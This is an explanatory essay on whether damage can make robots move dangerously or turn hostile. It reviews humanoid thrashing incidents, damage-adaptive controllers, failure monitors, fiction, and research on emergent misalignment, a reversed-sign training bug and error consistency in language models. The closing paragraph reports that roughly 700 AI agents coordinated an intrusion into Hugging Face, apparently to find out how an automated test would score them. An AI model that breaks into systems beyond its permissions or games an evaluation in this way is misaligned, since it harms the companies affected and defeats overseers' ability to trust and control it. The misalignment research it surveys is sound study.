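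A second H1 did much the same in July 2025, and this time the operators offered an explanation. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports that the robot swung about on a crane until the rig crashed down, narrowly missing people nearby. The robot belonged to REK, which stages robot fights. Cix Liv of REK blamed his own team for running a "full body policy" while the robot's feet were off the ground. A **policy** is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, and people in robotics mostly use the word for learned controllers.

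Liv's account is the most direct evidence that a hanging robot can thrash because its controller expects a floor. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had independently verified the clip and some viewers suspected a stunt. Liv had asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Still, a company that only wanted attention had no need to blame its own mistake.

### On the floor in Beijing

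In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back and flailed its arms and legs. NDTV writes that its remote-control connection had "reportedly" failed before it fell, and embeds a social media post with the same claim. Several engineers tried to hold the robot down and seemed unable to switch it off immediately. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* describes what is apparently the same robot, lying on the ground and continuously moving its legs after its remote had stopped working. Neither report names or quotes the maker.

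A lost link would explain why the operators couldn't stop the robot by remote. It doesn't explain the thrashing, because a humanoid's balance controller normally runs on board. There are at least three possible explanations, all of them inferences:

- The last command before the link failed was to walk, and the robot kept carrying it out on its back.
- The balance controller was still trying to correct a lean of 90 degrees.
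- The robot was trying to stand up and kept failing.

The robot's log could distinguish these three cases. For example, a frozen walking command would appear as a constant value, while an attempt to stand would appear as a switch to a different software routine. In all three cases, a rule that cut power to the motors when the link failed would have helped once the robot was on its back, because it could not fall any further.

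The third explanation has a precedent. In February 2026, a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. According to Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, it thrashed on the ground and hit a man who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who shared the video, wrote that Unitree's robots learn to do "whatever it takes" to stand up after a fall. Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot firm, so he may have an interest in criticising Unitree. But Landymore notes that other G1s often, but not always, thrash when they fall.

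If Chen is right, the robot acted as it did because its training rewarded getting up and took no account of a man leaning over it, not because it was broken or in an unfamiliar situation. That would be a design error, which a better reward or a rule about nearby people could correct.

Another robot at the Beijing conference also acted wrongly, but steadily rather than erratically. Adnkronos reports that it picked up too much speed on a running track, could not stop or turn, crashed into a barrier and fell backwards with sparks coming from its waist.

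### Kicks in Shaoxing and Medellín

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in the Chinese city of Shaoxing kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* identifies the robot as a Unitree and says that a movement test had just begun. It also says the robot kicked away a mobile phone, not a remote control.

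The robot's next movement may be the best clue. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, citing Reuters, reports that the robot finished with a gesture like a bow or a martial arts pose. A robot whose balance had failed would be unlikely to end that way. It looks more like a stored kung fu routine that started at the wrong moment, or with the operator standing too close, and ran to its end. This is an inference from the video, and it doesn't rule out the developers' explanation, since a faulty reading could have started the routine.

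A month later, a humanoid hit the Colombian streamer Westcol during a live broadcast from Medellín. 凤凰网's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, says he had put on music to show the robot's preset dance, and its swinging arm hit him on the back of the head. He fell but wasn't seriously hurt. Later the robot kicked in the glass door of a display cabinet, perhaps because of an operator's mistake. It then lost its balance, twitched on the floor and shut down. The article attributes the blow to the preset dance and poor sensing of nearby people, but doesn't name anyone who examined the robot.

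### The robot that lost part of its leg

Most of these robots had no confirmed damage. The clearest case of a broken part is Unitree's H2-X, which the company presented on 21 October 2026 as a robot for security and rescue work. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the robot lost part of a leg the next day, after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou. Unitree had not commented.

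The robot apparently just collapsed. HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車！宣傳片踢凹車門 現場騰空自爆飛腳* says it slumped onto the padded floor and the organisers halted the show. The article is inconsistent about whether the leg broke at take-off or on landing. 世界新聞網's *更能打？宇樹機器人發布次日斷腿 網嘲「守護不了自己」* says the robot lost its balance and fell on its side, and its right lower leg came off, with what looked like sparks at the knee. Neither article mentions thrashing, but they don't say whether the robot stopped by itself or someone switched it off.

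| Incident | Known damage | How it ended | Explanation, and where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, May 2025 | None reported | Still, after a worker moved the crane | The tether upset its balance (outsiders) |
| H1, July 2025 | None reported before it thrashed | The crane crashed to the ground | Its feet were off the floor (its operators) |
| G1, February 2026 | None reported | Not reported | It was trying to stand up (a man who says he works for another robot firm) |
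| Beijing, August 2026 | Remote link, reportedly | Staff struggled to switch it off | The lost link (press and social media) |
| Shaoxing, September 2026 | Possibly a sensor | A bow-like gesture | Control feedback or sensor calibration (its developers) |
| Medellín, October 2026 | None reported | It fell, twitched and shut down | A preset dance and poor sensing (a news article) |
| H2-X, October 2026 | Lower leg came off | It collapsed | None from the maker |

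These seven clips are poor evidence that damage makes learned controllers thrash, because the only robot that certainly broke fell over and, as far as the reports show, stayed down. They are better evidence that working humanoids can move dangerously when they hang from something, lie on the floor or perform too close to people. The sample is also biased, since few people share videos of robots that froze, and nobody has counted how often humanoids with hand-written controllers move dangerously in the same situations.

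### Learning that makes damage survivable

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that found a different gait after the researchers removed part of a leg. The robot worked out the shape of its own body by making a movement, measuring the result and comparing it with the predictions of several candidate models of itself. It chose further movements for which the models' predictions differed, so that it could rule out the wrong models fastest. It then used the best model to plan a way of walking. After the damage, it revised its model and found the new gait.

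Cully, Clune and colleagues took another approach in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). Before their six-legged robot went into use, a simulator built a large collection of different ways for it to walk and estimated how well each would work. After damage to its legs, the robot tried the most promising gait and measured its speed. A poor result also lowered the estimates for similar gaits, so the next attempt was usually quite different. The robot kept trying gaits until it found one that was good enough. It didn't have to work out which part had broken, because a limp that keeps the weight off one leg works equally well whether the motor has burnt out or the foot has come off.

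Newer controllers can adapt without a separate search. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single network for walking and wheeled robots, which its developers trained in simulation on a huge variety of randomly generated bodies. The network has a much longer memory than most walking controllers. It can use the recent history of commands and results to adjust to the body it is moving, and can draw on earlier falls to do better on later attempts. It can adjust to a dead motor in the same way as to any other unusual body. The tests on real robots included motor failures and changes in weight.

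The same idea helps explain why robots that use their hands may be harder to protect. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) survey large networks meant to work on many robots, and examine how much work remains before such a network can run on a particular body. They point out that lifting a cup can require a different grasp and different points of contact if the hand has a different number of fingers. They are writing about changing from one robot to another, but a hand that loses a finger presents a similar problem. Two robots that accept the same kind of command may also move differently in response to it.

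This research is evidence against the claim that learned controllers always fail badly, since they can keep a damaged robot working, though less well, when it would otherwise have stopped or fallen. But the two older experiments damaged legs and relied on working sensors to measure the result. If damage makes a sensor report twice the robot's true speed, a search for the fastest gait may settle on a bad one. Adapting to a missing leg is therefore weak evidence that a robot can adapt to a false reading, the kind of fault that brought down the 737 MAX aircraft.

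Adaptation can also look erratic, because a robot that tests one gait after another may lurch, fall and set off in a new direction each time. That does no harm on an empty floor, but near people it would be safer for the robot to stop and test new gaits only after someone has cleared the area.

### Catching a policy as it fails

If a network can't signal that a situation is new, a separate system has to monitor it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) divides the failures of learned policies into two kinds and uses a different detector for each. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. In a failure to progress, its movements are smooth and consistent but don't advance the task.

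Many policies for robot arms plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. The detector for erratic failures looks for conflicts between these plans, such as when one has the gripper moving left half a second from now and the next has it moving right at that same moment. A few conflicts are normal, so the researchers set a threshold using successful runs.

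A policy that steadily pushes a cup against the wall would pass that test. To catch this kind of failure, Agia and colleagues use a vision-language model to assess from images whether the robot is making progress on its task.

The delivery robot that ran at twice its target speed shows why both kinds of check are needed. A test for erratic behaviour would have missed the fault because the robot's commands were steady. A test for progress might also have missed it, since the robot was reaching its destination.

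A detector's usefulness also depends on how often it stops a robot that is working properly. In a hypothetical example, a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 50. A detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good runs makes 45 correct stops and about 48 needless ones. If a higher threshold cuts detection to 80% and false alarms to 1%, there are 40 correct stops and about 10 needless ones. Staff would probably trust the detector more at the higher threshold, even though it misses 10 failures instead of 5.

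Delay also matters, because a slow check might take two seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels half a metre. That may be acceptable if the arm is fumbling with a cup, but a robot's leg swinging at 5 metres per second covers the same distance in a tenth of a second. Comparing overlapping plans also does not work for a balance controller that calculates only its next movement, because there are no plans to compare.

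Stopping has had little attention from the people who build the largest robot networks. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage at which most of the work remained on a new robot, and put none in the category for safe stopping and recovery. Each could have only one main category, so some may still include a way to stop, and all three researchers agreed on the main category for only 10 of the 21. These limits don't undermine the survey's cautious conclusion that safe stopping has not yet become a central aim of the research. Domae and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which the network produces the movements and a separate, higher-level program decides when to stop.

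For the thrashing humanoids, that separate program could be very simple, releasing the motors whenever both feet had been off the ground for two seconds. Ordinary jumps wouldn't trigger it, because even a drop from 4 metres, like the one in Unitree's video of the H2-X, takes only about 0.9 seconds. A robot hanging from a crane can go limp safely, unlike a standing one, which may fall. A robot on the floor could also go limp and wait for a person to confirm that nobody was close before it tried to get up.

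A damaged sensor could defeat this check too. If a broken wire made both feet read zero while the robot was standing, the program would cut the power and the robot would fall. Checking the knee motors as well would make that less likely, because they usually have to hold up the robot's weight when it stands but not when it hangs. The program could then require both unloaded feet and unloaded knees before it cut the power.

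## Whether damage can make a machine turn hostile, as in fiction

A program that cuts the power to a thrashing robot works partly because the robot isn't trying to get around it, whereas a hostile robot would. A hostile robot would try to hurt people, and if one attempt failed it would try another, such as breaking down the door its victim had locked. That persistence distinguishes it from a robot whose arm happens to swing into someone. The idea that damage could make a robot hostile comes mainly from films and novels.

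### Why machines turn on people in the stories

Well-known stories give quite different reasons for what their machines do, and damage is only one of them:

| Work | What goes wrong | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| *Westworld* (1973) | A malfunction spreads among the robots of an amusement park | A robot gunslinger hunts a guest |
| *Chopping Mall* (1986) | Lightning damages the computer that controls a shopping centre's security robots | They kill people who have stayed after closing time |
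| *RoboCop* (1987) | The police robot ED-209 has a "glitch" | It shoots a man who has already dropped his gun |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The ship's computer, HAL 9000, has conflicting instructions | It kills most of the crew |
| "Runaround" (1942) | An order conflicts with a robot's rule of self-protection | It runs in circles |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Nothing: the machine works as built | It tries to kill a particular woman |

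*Westworld* comes closest to the popular idea of a damaged machine. The park's guns have sensors that should keep them from firing at anything as warm as a human body, but the gunslinger shoots one guest dead and steadily pursues another. When the staff cut the power, they accidentally trap themselves in the control room, while the robots keep running on stored charge.

ED-209 is more realistic. At a boardroom demonstration, an executive points a pistol at the robot and drops it when the robot orders him to. The robot counts down anyway and shoots him. It is following its ordinary routine for an armed suspect because of a false reading, much as the computers on the Qantas flight lowered the nose because of a false angle reading. Later in the film, it falls over while trying to go down a staircase.

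HAL and Speedy, the robot in Isaac Asimov's "Runaround", have similar problems but behave very differently. In *2010*, the sequel to *2001*, Arthur C. Clarke explains that HAL's builders designed it to report information accurately, and that officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Speedy has gone to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. The order was casual, so Speedy gives it little weight, and its makers had strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. Its self-protection outweighs the order near the pool, where it is in danger, but not farther away. Speedy therefore circles at the distance where the two balance, talking nonsense as if drunk, though no part has broken and nobody gets hurt.

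The Terminator is an example of degraded operation in a machine that was hostile from the start. Its goal was to kill its target before it took any damage, and the damage only makes it less able to do so. By the end of the film, an explosion has torn off its legs, but it still drags itself after her.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted them into pairs of hopes and matching fears. The hope for a life free of work, for example, is paired with the fear of becoming redundant. In their scheme, control connects the two sides of each pair. This may be why damage is so useful to scriptwriters, since a lightning strike can take control away from people in seconds, and the script doesn't have to explain why the machine's goals changed.

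The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines that predominate in Western stories, such as the Terminator, with the friends and tools of Japanese fiction, such as the robot cat Doraemon. The Royal Society based its review on discussions at four workshops in Cambridge and London, so the contrast rests more on expert judgement than on a count of stories.

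Fiction can influence even people who work with real machines. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls Asimov's laws of robotics a "storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Fiction's effect on the public is harder to measure. *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public, asked people to evaluate eight claims about AI drawn from the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had identified. Answers to such questions can show what people fear, but not whether the fear came from a film, a newspaper or their own experience. Newspapers also borrow from films, as the early reports of a berserk gun at Lohatlha suggest.

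### What a fault would have to do

To create something like the gunslinger, damage has to remove whatever restrains the machine, leave its skills intact and give it the goal of hurting people. The first two happen, though seldom together.

A robot arm whose emergency stop has failed unnoticed keeps moving parts from one machine to another. The failure makes any accident worse, but it does not change the arm's task.

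Language models allow a more direct test, because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests and can also leave that training out. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had never received this training. They gave it 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% on their measure of malicious or unethical answers. The failures were serious, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but they fell in a few narrow areas, so the model was not generally malicious even without the training.

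That is good evidence that a missing restraint doesn't create a hostile goal by itself. It is weaker evidence about damage, because the model never learned the restraint, whereas a fault would have to break an existing one. It also doesn't show how easily a random fault could do that.

A damaged machine keeps its skill best when the fault is in an input, as it was on the Qantas flight. It is harder to see how skill could survive a fault that changed the machine's aim, because in a neural network the same stored numbers often determine both. The robot arms in the bit-flip experiments either completed their task or failed at it, and neither outcome resembles becoming good at a different task.

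A random fault is least likely to supply the goal. A flipped bit in the delivery robot's stored target speed gives it a different target speed, and no value of that number means "chase the pedestrian". To chase someone, the robot would have to recognise people, predict where they were going and plan a new route whenever they got away. Even a tiny program of 125 bytes contains 1,000 bits, and the chance that random bits would match a particular program of that length is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Many different programs could make a robot chase people, but they are a vanishingly small share of all possible programs.

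This reasoning fails for a machine already programmed to attack people. Suppose an armed robot recognises people, tracks them and stores a label for each, with 0 for "friend" and 1 for "target". One flipped bit could make it aim at a friend. The fault only has to redirect a goal the designers gave it, as in ED-209's boardroom scene. The films therefore exaggerate much less about machines built to harm people. Ordinary safeguards can address this fault, such as storing each label several times and blocking the weapon from firing if the copies disagree.

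### A rule with its sign reversed

An unarmed machine can also seem to attack after a very small fault. Imagine a porter robot that carries bags and follows its owner at a distance of 2 metres, using the rule

approach speed = 0.5 × (distance − 2) metres per second.

When the owner is 3 metres away, the robot approaches at half a metre per second. When the owner is 1 metre away, it backs off at the same speed. If the sign bit of the stored 0.5 flips, the robot backs away from an owner who is 3 metres away and drives at one who is 1 metre away, speeding up as the gap closes and hitting them at nearly 1 metre per second.

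That would look like an attack to a bystander, but the fault has reversed one rule without giving the robot any interest in the result. An owner who steps back beyond 2 metres is safe, because the reversed rule then makes the robot drive away, faster and faster, whereas a hostile robot would follow.

Reversing a sign during training can have a more elaborate effect. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to read the start of a passage and choose the most positive and happy of four continuations. They used these choices to train a second network that gave any text a reward, and then trained the language model to write text with a high reward. Training on reward alone tends to go wrong, because the model can find nonsense that happens to score well. In samples from a model trained that way, the text breaks down into strings of repeated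 words. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from natural language:

score = reward − β × (distance from the original model's language),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language while pushing the model towards the lowest rewards. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

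The mathematics shows why the result was so fluent. With the correct sign, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each continuation by *e*^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the reversed sign, the multiplier is *e*^(−reward ÷ β). Suppose there are only three continuations and β is 0.5:

| Continuation | Reward | Share before training | Share after training, correct sign | Share after training, reversed sign |
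|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 99% | Almost 100% | 3% |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1% | 3 in a million | 97% |
| Gibberish | −3 | 1 in a billion | Under 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 million |

The explicit text and the gibberish have the same reward, but the gibberish stays rare because the original model almost never wrote it.

In this real case, a small error left a machine's skill intact but gave it a thoroughly bad aim. The error was a programming mistake, not damage, and its effect depended on much that people had already built. The ratings already described the worst text in detail, the penalty protected the model's fluency, and training applied the reversed sign repeatedly. The main experiments used two million continuations. A flipped bit in a finished robot does not start a similar search for the worst possible behaviour.

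The exception would be a robot that keeps learning while it works, or a fault in the computers that do the training. A permanent fault that reversed the sign of the reward every time could, in principle, have the same effect as the bug. The fault would have to affect one particular number without disrupting the rest of the training, and the people in charge would have to miss the result. Ziegler and colleagues suggest guarding against such mistakes by letting anyone who rates the text halt the training, just as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line.

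### Bad code and bad characters

Betley and colleagues (2025) produced a better-known result. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers in which the code had security holes, according to Wang and colleagues. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that it also advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

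Wang and colleagues reproduced it and got similar results from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was robbing a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the original study, neither secure code nor insecure code given for an educational purpose caused the problem. The educational code was still insecure, so the problem seems to have come from what the answers implied about the character of whoever was giving them.

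The networks' internal activity provides some support for this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the badly trained models reduced their malice.

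Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of such features by running a million web documents through four smaller models. The documents that activated the harmful features most strongly included recurring stories about villains, domination and the pursuit of power. This considerably strengthens the case that damage could turn a machine hostile, because a language model has already learned from stories what villains are like, and a fault would only have to trigger that behavior.

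How likely a random change is to do that depends on how many of the network's features lead to one. As well as about 30 features per model that looked relevant, Vetter and colleagues strengthened 50 random ones in each of three models. They recorded the highest rate of harmful answers that each feature produced while the text still mostly made sense:

| Model | Average for chosen features | Average for random features |
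|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages for the chosen features are low because most of them did nothing, but in a fourth model a single feature reached 62%. The random features were drawn from the 200 that harmful training had strengthened most, so they were more likely to produce coherent malice than truly random ones, but almost none did.

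This is the closest these studies come to testing random damage, but the resemblance is weak. Strengthening a feature pushes the whole network in one consistent direction at every word, while a flipped bit changes one number and may have no effect. The result makes it doubtful that random faults often make a model hostile. It doesn't rule out that they sometimes weaken a model's refusals, which would be enough to cause harm if someone asked for something dangerous.

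Other findings also suggest that the training rearranged a working network instead of breaking it. Wang and colleagues removed the malicious behaviour of the model trained on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably make them malicious, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did have that effect. The change therefore needs thousands of suitable examples, in a suitable form and all encouraging the same behaviour, which heat, wear and radiation don't provide.

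The malice of these models is also easy to overstate. In Vetter and colleagues' tests, between 17% and 35% of answers were harmful, on eight questions that earlier researchers had picked to reveal the problem. The models were only writing text, and writing a sentence about enslaving humanity is very different from planning to do it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust, though its experiments use only one model and one set of bad financial advice.

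### Whether errors add up to a goal

A machine that sometimes sounds like a villain may not be pursuing any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tried to measure this by splitting the errors of language models into a consistent and an inconsistent part.

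The split is a standard one in statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. Suppose a robot arm should put a cup on a mark, and the error is the average squared distance by which it misses:

| Where the cup lands | Bias² | Variance | Inconsistent share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
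| Always 3 cm to the left | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 cm left or 3 cm right, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 1 cm or 5 cm to the left, equally often | 9 | 4 | 31% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It roughly separates steady wrong action from erratic wrong action. A machine that kept pursuing a hostile goal should make mostly consistent errors.

They usually asked each model the same question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, fixing software, and safety, including the model's attitude to being switched off. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from China. All were from 2025, and stronger models have since overtaken them.

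The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate as the short ones.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep following it.

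Averaging several attempts made the errors more consistent, because the scatter fell in proportion to the number of attempts. This helps with exam questions, but not with physical actions that can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a cup. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may often resemble industrial accidents. However, they expect consistent errors to dominate when a system is trained with a badly chosen objective. The reversed sign in Ziegler and colleagues' training would fit that exception.

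RobertM, who writes on the forum LessWrong, points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the ratio doesn't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. A model that hardly ever errs counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. He also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that errors due to a lack of ability are poor evidence about what a very capable AI would try to do.

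The delivery robot whose sensor reports half its actual speed always travels at exactly twice its target speed, but it isn't pursuing anything. Consistent errors in a damaged machine are therefore hardly evidence of a hostile goal, though inconsistent errors may count against one.

The researchers accepted some of this in the discussion under RobertM's post. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the clumsier but more accurate "cross-sample error-consistency". Another apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which they revised. He still defended the paper's finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks, which he considered extremely robust, and replied that a model secretly working towards its own ends would show up in the measurements as consistent error.

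*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of long and short attempts. For some questions, short arguments may be able to support only one answer, while long arguments can support several. The answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering. This is a reasonable alternative explanation, but it doesn't change the finding that longer attempts went wrong in more varied ways on these tests.

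The same arithmetic applies to the malicious models. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 35% of the time, the highest rate that Vetter and colleagues got from training, and each harmful answer counts as an error of 1. If every question has the same 35% chance of drawing a harmful answer, bias² is 0.35², or about 0.12, and the variance is about 0.23, so roughly 65% of the error is inconsistent. But if the model always answers some questions harmfully and never the others, the error is entirely consistent, even though the overall rate is the same. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) hints that the errors are partly inconsistent, since it finds that models trained on harmful data give less stable answers when they play the same character and face the same question again.

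All of these models were intact, so this is not direct evidence of how a damaged one would behave. Intact systems also do not always fail in scattered ways. In July 2026, undamaged AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack they coordinated over several days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how an automated test would score them.
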